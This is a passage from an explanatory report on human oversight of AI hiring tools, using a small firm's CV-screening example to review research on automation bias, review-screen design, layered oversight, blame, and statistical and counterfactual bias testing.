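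An explanation for a CV verdict should therefore give the office manager something to check. One line of the CV can disprove "no accounting work since 2015", but not a vague judgment such as "limited accounting experience". *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely more on a language model, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. A provider could likewise show the CV lines behind each reason.

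Those lines would not reveal what the tool had overlooked. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people noticed contradictions and invented facts in an AI's reasoning more readily than missing steps. They also caught fewer errors when they agreed with its conclusion. If the tool ignored the second page of the restaurant CV, its explanation would still look right.

Some providers might instead break the score into parts, such as one for skills and one for experience. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that assessed photos and specifications. When the two assessments agreed, showing them separately made people follow the AI more, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Showing a disagreement did not change people's decisions.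 Written explanations did improve people's accuracy in this experiment, apparently because they followed a mostly correct AI more often.

### Showing how sure the system is

A confidence figure could help an overseer decide which cases to check. Bansal and colleagues split the reviews of each product in half by how confident the AI was. The less confident half contained seven of the AI's eight errors. But they first had to adjust the AI's confidence using reviews with known answers, because the raw figures were unreliable. A provider of hiring software can't do this properly for rejected applicants, since it never learns how they would have performed.

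The evidence that people use such figures well is mixed. In both of Cohen and colleagues' comparisons, showing probabilities did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's answer alone. Marusich and colleagues, however, cite an earlier experiment of their own in which information about uncertainty did help. *Is That Clear?* mentions a finding that people rely less on a language model that expresses doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure". Relying less on the model helps only if it expresses doubt more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

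The office manager could easily mistake the applicant's score for a confidence figure, and read a score of 58 with a cut-off of 65 as 58% confidence.

### When a person improves on the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence figures made no significant difference.

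Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. The two together did better than either alone when people were better, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people alone identified 81% of birds correctly, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

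Most of these experiments predate the widespread use of generative AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update that AI agents compile automatically from new studies of generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). It covered 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. This time, studies with explanations showed larger gains over people alone. That could be because explanations make people more likely to follow an AI that is better than they are, so it doesn't show that explanations help anyone catch errors.

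If the tool assesses bookkeepers better than the office manager does, her review may well increase the number of errors. But these averages mostly measure how well people perform a task. The law also requires oversight to protect applicants' rights, so an employer can't drop the reviewer just because the tool scores higher on average.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

In the 2026 update, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results. One way to divide it is to let the system handle clear cases and send the others to a person, as the German banks do with their yellow ratings. On the visual puzzles, accuracy was 60.5% when participants decided every case. Cohen and colleagues calculated afterwards, from the same answers, that accuracy would have been 69.5% if the AI's answer had stood whenever its first choice was clearly ahead of its second. They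 did not test this on new participants.

When the system withholds a recommendation, people may treat that as advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for hospital patients who were short of breath. On decisions where the AI was wrong, the clinicians were right 62% of the time without it and 50% of the time when they saw its advice. Hiding the wrong advice and telling them that the model "defers to you" restored part of the lost accuracy, but they still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. An office manager who sees "no recommendation" might similarly assume that the applicant has nothing special to offer.

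The experiment also had an advantage over real tools, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which advice to hide. A hiring tool has to use its own confidence score, which may be high even when its verdict is wrong. If it loses the page with the restaurant owner's accounts work, it may reject him with high confidence and never send his application to a person. Under the GDPR, a rejection that no person reviews also looks like a solely automated decision.

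### Deciding before seeing the advice

When a case does reach the overseer, the provider can design the interface to make her think before she sees the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with something similar. In one design, they made their own choice first and could revise it after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

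The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove. The AI identified it correctly 75% of the time.

| Design | Followed wrong advice | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Advice and explanation shown immediately | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Designs that made people think first | 48% | 27% | 57% |

The designs that made people think first reduced automation bias substantially but hardly changed overall accuracy, which suggests that people did slightly worse when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, people who made their own estimate first did only slightly better than those who saw the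 model's estimate immediately.

Buçinca and colleagues also asked participants how much they enjoyed demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, the new designs raised the share of fully correct answers, including the right replacement, from 2% to 11% among those who enjoyed it. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient to replace, so an office manager who dislikes demanding mental work might still benefit on simpler checks.

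Participants rated the new designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but did not like them significantly less. People who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a provider that chooses the screen its customers like best could end up with one on which they miss more errors.

These effects may be smaller at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. An office manager has more reason to care about the choice of a new bookkeeper than an online worker has to care about a stranger's lunch, because the manager will have to work with the bookkeeper.

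### Asking for a written reason

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports an experiment in which 129 university students wrote a short research proposal. Each student received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1, four of them deliberately flawed, for example by citing invented references. Students who had to explain in writing why they accepted or rejected each suggestion accepted 41% of the flawed ones, compared with 65% among students who only had to choose. They accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81% in the other group.

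This is encouraging because the students caught more errors without rejecting more good advice. But many of their reasons were superficial, and an office manager could type "not suitable" as her reason 160 times. If she caught errors and rejected good advice at the same rates as the students who gave reasons, her review of the CV tool's 200 verdicts would also raise the number of errors from 20 to about 33. At the other students' rates, the number would rise to about 47.

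Tao and colleagues required a reason for every decision, whereas the Polish job centres required one only when a counsellor changed a profile. This difference probably matters. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labelling data and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that the law may encourage providers to design systems that people correct too often. A screen that requires a written paragraph to confirm a decision but only one click to override it would encourage this, so both should take the same effort. Prompts can also stop working if there are too many. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some attempts to make people think have worsened automation bias, and that physicians can develop "alert fatigue".

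### Planting errors among the real cases

Another option is to mix in a few invented applicants with wrong verdicts and tell the overseer afterwards which ones she missed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concerns people who review AI agents' work, proposes measuring the share of planted flaws they miss. It compares this to testing medical laboratories by mixing samples whose results are known to the tester, but not to the laboratory, with those of real patients. It found no published test of this kind for human reviewers at the AI companies.

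Planted cases could also make checking feel more worthwhile. If a tool makes four errors in 200 verdicts, planting eight more would let the office manager come across an error about every 50 minutes instead of every two and a half hours, and would add 24 minutes of reading. Under Dell'Acqua's model, she would then check more carefully, but that is a prediction, and she might also start to suspect correct verdicts.

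*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error someone thought to plant. For example, a provider that doesn't know its tool loses the second page of CVs won't plant a CV with a missing page.

### What overseers ask for

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people who had marked university work to oversee an AI that had marked 82 test answers. They had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most started re-marking everything, then realised they couldn't finish. "You still had to read everything, you still had to assess everything," one said. Participants described feeling bored, tired, frustrated or useless.

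Checking marks lacked what made marking interesting, because a checker mostly confirms an existing judgment instead of forming one, but it carried the same responsibility. One participant had a better experience because he concentrated on students the AI might wrongly fail. Checking rejected applicants could give an office manager a similar purpose, since each error she finds may give somebody a chance at a job.

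The participants then designed their own screens on paper. They wanted to know exactly what their job was and where the AI was weak. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers, for example to bring up borderline cases, and three of them wanted confidence figures. One participant wanted to begin with the AI's least certain marks, "where they need me most". The participants also wanted to discuss odd cases with colleagues, which a company's only office manager can't do.

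Two groups left out the "accept" button for individual tests because it tempted them to mark every answer again. They preferred to check a selection and then accept all the tests with one button at the end. This makes the work more bearable, but in hiring, that button would also confirm every rejection the reviewer hadn't opened. Faas and colleagues did not test whether the new designs would help people find more errors, and the participants had never used AI for marking.

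### Two screens for the same applicant

Suppose the office manager reaches the man who ran the restaurant. The screen is designed for speed and shows him as one row in a list, with "58", a red "reject" and "limited accounting experience". The "confirm" button is large and already selected. To disagree, she would have to open his file, find a menu and type an explanation, so she clicks "confirm".

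A screen that collects her judgment first shows both pages of his CV next to the job requirements, without a score. She has to say whether he can do the bookkeeping and mark where the CV shows it. She answers "yes" and marks the line about six years of accounts. The tool's verdict appears only after she answers, with its reason and the lines it relied on. Because the verdict differs from hers, she has to make a final decision and write one sentence to support it, whichever way she decides.

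She may still defer to the tool, as many people did in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. But she will at least have read the second page, and the screen will have recorded her first answer. Her employer or the provider can test her on cases with known answers to see whether she often changes correct answers after seeing the verdict.

The table compares the time each screen takes for 200 applicants. It also includes a mixed version, in which she judges first for the 40 applicants the tool advanced, the 40 rejected applicants closest to the cut-off and 20 chosen at random from the other 120. All the times are assumptions: three minutes to read a CV, 18 seconds to record a judgment and compare it with the verdict, one minute to settle a disagreement, and six seconds to confirm a rejection without reading the CV. Another assumption is that she disagrees with the tool on 15% of the applicants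 she judges first.

| Minutes spent | Screen designed for speed | Judgment first for everyone | Mixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading CVs | 120 (40 CVs) | 600 (200 CVs) | 300 (100 CVs) |
| Recording and comparing judgments | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Settling disagreements | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Confirming unread rejections | 16 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 136 | 690 | 355 |

Asking for her judgment first on every applicant takes eleven and a half hours, which is longer than reading all 200 CVs without a tool. The owner would be paying for a second opinion and saving no time. The mixed version takes just under six hours, about four hours less than using no tool.

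The man from the restaurant scored only seven points below the cut-off, so he would probably be among the 40 rejected applicants whose CVs she reads. If the tool had lost his second page and given him a score of 20, he would have only a one-in-six chance, through the random selection, of anyone reading his CV.

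## What can someone check who cannot evaluate the model?

An office manager with the CV open can check a good deal about the tool's verdict without knowing how the tool works, just as a cashier who doesn't understand the scanner can see that a receipt lists three loaves when the bag holds two. But the manager could miss a small error that affects every verdict. If a shop's scale reads 2% too heavy, every receipt for apples looks right, and nobody will find the fault without test weights.

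### Judging a case and judging the model

Whether a model is good overall and whether it is right about one applicant are separate questions. Even a tool that picks applicants at random will correctly reject many who couldn't do the job.

| | Question about the model | Question about one case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How many of its verdicts are wrong? | Is this verdict wrong about this applicant? |
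| Bias | Do equally good applicants from different groups get different scores? | Does the reason for this rejection have anything to do with the job? |
| Validity | Do people with higher scores turn out to be better bookkeepers? | Does this CV show the work that the job involves? |

To answer the questions about the model, a firm needs data on many applicants, including how they later performed, and someone who can analyse it. To answer the questions about one case, the reviewer needs the file and a knowledge of the job. With those, a generalist can do at least six things:

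- Check the facts. If the tool lists the jobs and diplomas it found, she can compare the list with the CV. A loan clerk can compare the income on the screen with the payslips.
- Look for circumstances that the tool missed or could not take into account, such as an illness behind a two-year gap.
- Compare the use with the purpose in the provider's instructions. A tool for screening sales staff may be no good for bookkeepers, and a score for small consumer loans may mean little for a mortgage.
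- Ask whether the stated reason bears on the decision. "No driving licence" is a poor reason to reject someone for a desk job.
- Ask the applicant. A ten-minute call can often settle what a CV leaves unclear.
- Set the tool aside, for one applicant or for all of them.

An office manager can check the facts much more easily if the provider shows her what went into the model. Article 14 of the AI Act covers interpreting the output but doesn't mention the input. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* points out that understanding the input can matter just as much. If she sees only a score and "limited accounting experience", she has to guess that the tool lost a page.

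She also has to make the same checks for every applicant. If she looks for innocent explanations only for applicants she likes, she is practising selective adherence, even if each explanation is true.

### Three rejected applicants

Suppose the tool rejected the man from the restaurant because it lost the second page of his CV. When the office manager reads that page, she can see his six years of accounts, which disprove the stated reason, so she doesn't have to weigh her opinion against the tool's.

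Another applicant spent eleven years as a purser on ferries. The tool read her CV correctly and scored her 49, with the reason "no bookkeeping role", which is true because she never held a job with that title. The office manager isn't sure what a purser does, so she calls and learns that the applicant paid a crew of 60 and balanced the ship's takings every night. The office manager can now decide based on the relevant facts, though she may still conclude that the applicant knows too little about tax returns.

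She can't count on the tool to send her such cases. In its 2025 briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, lists relying on a tool to do so among several mistaken assumptions about oversight. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may have no way to pass the case to a person. With a score far below the cut-off, the purser might never come up for review.

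The last of the three trained as a bookkeeper in Turkey and has three years' experience. The tool takes six points off for any foreign diploma, so she gets 61 instead of 67 and misses the cut-off of 65. The stated reason is "less experience than other candidates", which is true, because most of the 40 applicants the tool advanced have more. The office manager checks every fact in the file, finds nothing wrong and confirms the rejection.

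The office manager hasn't been careless. Many of the 160 rejected applicants could probably keep a small company's books, so she has to judge whether this applicant belongs among the best 40. To do that from the file, she would need to rate CVs consistently enough to notice a difference of six points in a hundred, and probably few people could give the same CV the same mark twice, a month apart.

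Counting the foreign-trained applicants who advanced might raise suspicion, since only one of the 20 did. But the count doesn't show which of the other 19 lost their place because of the diploma. Someone who knew about the six-point deduction could find them at once by looking for foreign-trained applicants with scores from 59 to 64.

With little technical knowledge, the office manager could copy the CV, replace the Turkish diploma with a local one and run it through the tool again. A rise in the score from 61 to 67 would be an important finding, though she would need to run each version several times because a language model may score the same CV differently each time. But she would first have to suspect the diploma, rather than the name, the address or the gap in 2019. She would also be testing the model rather than reviewing a case.

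*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a monitor that alerts the overseer to possibly unfair outputs while the system is in use. An alert would at least show her that a file needs a closer look, and with experience she might learn to predict which applicants the tool treats unfairly. The paper suggests that the monitor could lead to better decisions but does not measure whether it does. She would also still need someone to build the monitor and check that its alerts were right.

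### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Baum and colleagues, who wrote *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take reducing risk to be the main purpose of oversight. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has:

- causal power, meaning that she can make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough to recognise a risk and what to do about it;
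- self-control, meaning that she can choose a course of action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

Competence isn't listed separately because it improves oversight by helping the overseer meet the other conditions. A competent overseer is more likely to notice a risk, stay attentive and use her powers well.

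The office manager seems to have causal power, since she can change "reject" to "advance" with a click. But if the owner then interviews only the ten highest scorers, the purser, with her 49 points, would get no interview even if the office manager advanced her. Sterz and colleagues call such a choice a "pseudo-option". For a tool that assesses university applicants, they think it might be enough if the overseer can overrule the output and report problems to the provider. By that standard, the office manager has enough power over single cases if the owner respects her decisions. She probably can't stop using the tool without the owner's consent.

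She has epistemic access for the man from the restaurant as soon as she opens his file, and for the purser after a phone call. She lacks it for the woman who trained in Turkey, and rereading the CV won't help.

Even a disciplined person can lose the self-control that oversight requires if the job is monotonous. One of the paper's examples is overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind can't help wandering. Reading 160 rejected CVs takes eight hours, and most of the rejections are correct. An office manager who also answers the phone and runs the payroll may intend to read them all but be skimming by the fortieth.

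The office manager's intentions may also conflict. In a similar example, an HR manager has to prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look slightly weaker, the HR manager can't fully do both. The office manager has the same conflict, and she has a further reason to hurry if she is keeping the books herself until someone takes the job.

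These conditions are more useful for identifying what an overseer lacks than for proving that she is good enough. Her knowledge must be "sufficient", but the paper leaves the amount open because it depends on the situation.

### Dividing oversight into layers

The woman who trained in Turkey needs an overseer who looks at many scores together. Gaube and colleagues include this role in their 2026 framework, which divides oversight into at least three layers. Real-time overseers check and correct single outputs. Systemic overseers watch the system over days or weeks and can have it redesigned or retrained. Compliance overseers make sure its use meets legal and contractual duties.

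Their hiring example is a tool that scores video interviews. Applicants record answers to set questions, and one part of the software transcribes them. Another part, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, rates each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower the score.

| Layer | Overseer in the example | What they watch | What they can do | In the 30-person company |
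|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Sound quality and transcription errors for each applicant | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently | Office manager |
| Systemic | Technician | Performance and fairness across groups of applicants | Warn the others or stop the scoring | Nobody |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Whether reported problems amount to unfairness | Stop the scoring and suggest a remedy | Nobody, unless the owner does it |

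The hiring manager can compare a recording with its transcript without knowing statistics. If an applicant says "I reconciled the ledger" and the software writes "I recognised the letter", the manager can ignore the score and listen to the interview. But someone who corrects one applicant at a time may not realise that the software makes similar errors with most people who have an accent. The technician can see that these applicants score lower on average, but may not know why until the hiring manager reports the garbled transcripts.

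The layers are roles, so one person can fill several of them. The office manager could act as both hiring manager and compliance officer, but this wouldn't give her the technician's skills or a second opinion on her own decisions. If two people share the oversight, each might leave a problem to the other, a risk the researchers noticed when they filled in their template for the hiring example.

The example illustrates who could do what, but doesn't measure how many errors three layers would catch. It also shows why expecting the hiring manager to find group-level bias is unreasonable, since even an organisation with all three roles gives that job to someone else.

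### When review makes a bad tool acceptable

Many laws nevertheless rely on the person who sees the individual case. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green, who ran the loan experiments with Chen, concludes that most research gives little reason to think people can do what these policies require.

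Green argues that staff's job gets harder when they have to correct an algorithm that predicts better than they do, because judging a prediction is harder than making one. He doubts that explanations, training or the authority to overrule the algorithm can fully solve the problem. In London, police officers judged three times as many of a face-recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were.

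His second objection is that ineffective review does harm by making a flawed system look safe to use. If a tool needs so many corrections that nobody would trust it alone, its owners should improve it or stop using it. But with a reviewer in place, they can keep using it unchanged and still say that a human decides.

Green finds this contradiction in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court let judges consider a score for the risk of reoffending as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

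The objection applies fully to the woman who trained in Turkey. The provider can tell its customers, and the owner can tell her, that a person reviews every rejection. That may be true, but it doesn't help her. The review may even make things worse, because a rejection that the office manager has checked against the file looks better founded than one straight from a machine.

Green's argument is weaker in the case of the man from the restaurant. The office manager only has to see that the stated reason contradicts page two, which is easier than predicting who will make a good bookkeeper, let alone predicting it better than the tool. Much of Green's evidence comes from experiments in which people had no such fact to check, and he acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County, who could consult the original records, overrode many errors. His article is about governments, though he notes that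 much of the analysis also applies elsewhere.

An overseer can therefore be useful and still falsely reassure people who overestimate what she can do. In an honest notice to applicants, the firm would say that a person checks the facts in each file, without suggesting that this person can tell whether the tool is fair.

### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human in an automated system can protect the technology by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

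At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, part of the reactor core melted in 1979 after operators shut off pumps that were cooling it. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which was misleading because that tank stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Yet two weeks later, a newspaper blamed the accident primarily on "human error" in a front-page headline.

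Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a software fault caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses. The screen showed that no dose had been delivered, so technicians gave another. The manufacturer took most of the blame. Elish suggests this was because the technicians couldn't have known anything was wrong unless a patient complained of pain, and because the accidents became public only after months of investigation had traced the fault.

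The office manager's position is closer to the technicians' in the case of the woman who trained in Turkey, because bias of this kind comes to light slowly, if at all, and nothing in the file could have warned her. She is more open to blame over the man from the restaurant, because anyone who opens his CV afterwards will see the six years of accounts and wonder how she missed them. They won't see that the owner gave her two hours for 200 applications. The notes that help her employer prove that a person reviewed the file also identify her as the reviewer.

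Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and most of her cases are accidents that made the news. A bookkeeper's rejection won't make the news, but firms and public bodies also blame the nearest person for less dramatic failures. Green describes how Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false match by face-recognition software. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

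People without real control may not feel responsible. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash than those with one. If an office manager feels the same about her screen, the firm has someone to blame for errors but nobody who feels responsible for preventing them.

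Fear of blame may also stop an overseer from using her authority, as it seems to have done in the Polish job centres. The EDPS insists that organisations shouldn't use a human in the process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

### Reasons for a human besides accuracy

Some people defend human oversight even where it doesn't reduce errors. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) discusses two reasons for oversight besides correcting errors and bias. One is accountability. Software can't compensate a person it has harmed, and the threat of a penalty doesn't deter it, so a human or an organisation must be legally answerable for the decision.

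The other is empathy. In their example, a student keeps doing badly in exams. A teacher who talks to him might learn that he is looking after his siblings, and could give him more time or a different kind of test. A system that applies the same standard to everyone would just record another poor grade. Green also cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm.

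An applicant may reasonably want a person to hear her even if the answer stays the same, which is a reason to give her a real hearing. An office manager who confirms 160 rejections in 16 minutes shows nobody empathy, and an applicant who learned about it might feel more insulted than if the firm had admitted that a machine decided. Empathy can also be unfair when it reaches only some people. The purser gets a call because her career is interesting, while the woman who trained in Turkey gets none because her CV looks ordinary.

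An applicant who appeals may supply a fact that the CV left out, as the purser did, and several complaints together can reveal a pattern that no single file shows. If three of the 19 rejected foreign-trained applicants write to ask why, the office manager has a reason to count how many such applicants were rejected, even though she would uphold each rejection on its own. But Green objects that a right to human review relies on people to seek help after a decision has harmed them, and that many lack the knowledge or means. A remedy can also come too late, because the company may have hired another bookkeeper by the time anyone reconsiders the purser's application.

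The four conditions suggest a way to assign accountability without making the office manager a moral crumple zone, blamed because she is closest to the decision. In Sterz and colleagues' account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and several people can share responsibility. The office manager is responsible for the decision about the man from the restaurant if she had time to read his file. If she didn't, the owner who set her hours bears more of the responsibility. Neither of them could have seen the deduction for foreign diplomas, but the provider could have tested for it.

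Corrêa and colleagues say the AI Act only partly supports these aims. They criticise how it divides oversight duties between providers and deployers, and its lack of rules on organisation-level oversight and on how long oversight should last.

### Proof before use

Green opposes letting algorithms decide alone. He proposes that a public agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would first publish a report showing that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed human oversight works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. He cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

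The report would have to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. The algorithm can do most of the deciding if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. In the remaining cases, people should decide by default and use the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions. By this standard, a firm shouldn't use a CV tool that nobody has tested on bookkeepers, even if the office manager checks it.

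Green suggests testing oversight first on laypeople, because it is quick and cheap, and then on the staff who will do the job. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how those staff use the algorithm. A company of 30 people has no city council to ask and can't run experiments, but it still makes sense to require evidence, whoever has to produce it.

Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, a firm could argue in hindsight that almost any arrangement was the best possible one. They suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by testing overseers when a checklist gives no clear result.

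Suppose someone tests a group of office managers on 200 CVs with known answers. The managers make an average of 36 errors on their own and 26 when they review the tool's verdicts, while the tool alone makes 20. The tool improves the managers' decisions, so it passes one half of Green's test. But their review results in six more errors than the tool makes alone, so it fails the other half, which requires that people can perform the oversight. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people did better with AI than without it but worse than the better of the two alone, which suggests that such results may be common.

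It would help to break the result down by the kind of error:

| Kind of error by the tool | Number | Corrected on review |
|---|---|---|
| Misread CV | 8 | 7 |
| Unusual career | 6 | 4 |
| Deduction for a foreign diploma | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 11 |

The office managers corrected 11 errors but also rejected 17 correct verdicts, which left 26 errors. If most of those 17 rejections were hunches, the provider could ask reviewers to overrule the tool only when they can name a fact that it missed or got wrong. If this cut the wrong rejections from 17 to 4 and the managers still made the same 11 corrections, 13 errors would remain, fewer than the tool makes alone. Six of the 13 would be the applicants with foreign diplomas.

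## What does being small change, and who can do the rest?

The office manager in the 30-person company can open the restaurant owner's CV and phone the purser, but she can't discover that the tool takes six points off for a foreign diploma. A large bank might have an analyst who could. To find such a pattern, the small company has to rely on someone outside it, such as the provider, an auditor, a trade association or a regulator, or on a second AI system.

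### What a small firm lacks and what it has

Much of a small firm's disadvantage comes from having few decisions to spread the work over. The half-day course takes everyone 200 minutes, which is two minutes per vacancy for a recruiter who fills 100 a year and 100 minutes per vacancy for an office manager who fills two. Reading the provider's instructions and testing the tool after an update also take about as long in a small firm as in a large one.

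A small firm has little bargaining power. A bank that buys licences for thousands of staff can demand test results before it signs, but an office manager at a small firm accepts the standard terms on a website. If the provider won't answer her questions, she can do little except cancel.

She also has nobody to check her work except the owner, who may have told her whom to prefer in the first place.

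Small firms have some advantages, though. A recruiter in a large company who distrusts a tool may have to convince several departments, while an owner can stop using it the same afternoon. The overseer also often knows the job well. If the firm is hiring a bookkeeper, she may have been doing the books herself since the last one left. She can also meet the applicants and ask five of them to reconcile a bank statement, and she will probably learn more from that than from their scores. The credit staff at the American suppliers did best when they had this kind of information of their own.

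The same closeness can do harm. Nobody overrules an owner's prejudices, and the Chinese loan officers did worse with borrowers from their own hometown. Meeting applicants also doesn't help the good ones the tool rejected, since they never get an interview.

### What firms say about their oversight

Managers say it is important for a person to critically review AI results. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026, including 448 firms with 5 to 19 staff. Managers considered either standardised tasks, such as data maintenance, or tasks that need judgment, such as preparing individual recommendations. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the importance of this review at 4.3 for standardised tasks and slightly higher for tasks that need judgment.

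The average covers firms of all sizes in the sample, and the questions were about office work in general, not decisions about applicants or borrowers. Few managers would say in a survey that checking is unimportant, and as with the Eurobarometer poll, the answers don't show how much anyone checks.

Sharma, a consultant, reports less flattering impressions in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, based on readiness assessments at about a dozen organisations. Many assumed that the hard part was "the vendor's job". When Sharma asked who oversaw a system, teams pointed to an organisational chart, which didn't show who reviewed the system's outputs or when that person should intervene. Teams could usually name three or four AI systems before someone from human resources mentioned a screening tool on trial. Sharma founded a firm that works in this field, and so has a reason to find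 gaps. A dozen clients also can't represent small firms, and many seem to have been larger.

### Too few applicants to see a pattern

Suppose a small firm's tool has screened 30 men and 30 women, advancing 6 of the men (20%) and 3 of the women (10%). Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a *p*-value of about 0.47, meaning that if sex made no difference and the tool advanced nine of these 60 people, a gap at least this large would appear nearly half the time.

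American regulators often use a rule of thumb instead, called the four-fifths rule. They divide one group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio, and treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Here the ratio is 0.5. But even if the tool gave all 60 people the same 15% chance of being selected, the ratio would fall below 0.8 about 70% of the time.

To detect a real difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a firm needs roughly this many people in each group, where *p̄* is the average of the two rates:

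*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For rates of 20% and 10%, the formula gives 199 people in each group. With only 30 in each group, Fisher's test would detect that difference about one time in ten.

| Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio | People needed in each group | Vacancies needed, with 60 applicants each |
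|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0.25 | about 75 | 3 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.50 | about 200 | 7 |
| 20% | 15% | 0.75 | about 900 | 30 |
| 20% | 16% | 0.80 | about 1,450 | 48 |

The company with 200 applicants for a bookkeeping job can detect gaps between groups more easily than most. If half of them are women, two such vacancies would be enough to detect a gap of ten percentage points. But only one in ten of its applicants trained abroad, so detecting the same gap for them would take about 120 foreign-trained applicants and 1,060 others, or six vacancies. At two vacancies a year, that takes three years, and the provider will probably have changed the model by then.

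### What the provider can test

The provider can find the deduction for foreign diplomas without waiting for more applicants by swapping the diploma on 50 CVs and scoring both versions of each. If the score for the same CV typically varies by about five points from one run to the next, the average difference across 50 pairs would be accurate to within about two points, so a six-point deduction would stand out clearly. The test needs far fewer people than an analysis of the firm's records would, because the two versions of each CV differ only in the diploma.

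Researchers call this counterfactual testing. It finds only the kinds of bias that someone thinks to look for, and providers have not always looked. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites a 2018 market survey by Bogen and Rieke, who found that bias testing was widely absent. More providers may test now, although the ICO's later audits still found much to improve.

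Testing costs little per customer, but the customer has to trust a company that is checking its own product. An office manager can at least ask specific questions:

- How many applicants for jobs like this one did you test the tool on, and how many verdicts were wrong?
- What happens to the score if only the diploma, the name or a career break changes?
- Did you repeat these tests after the last change of model?
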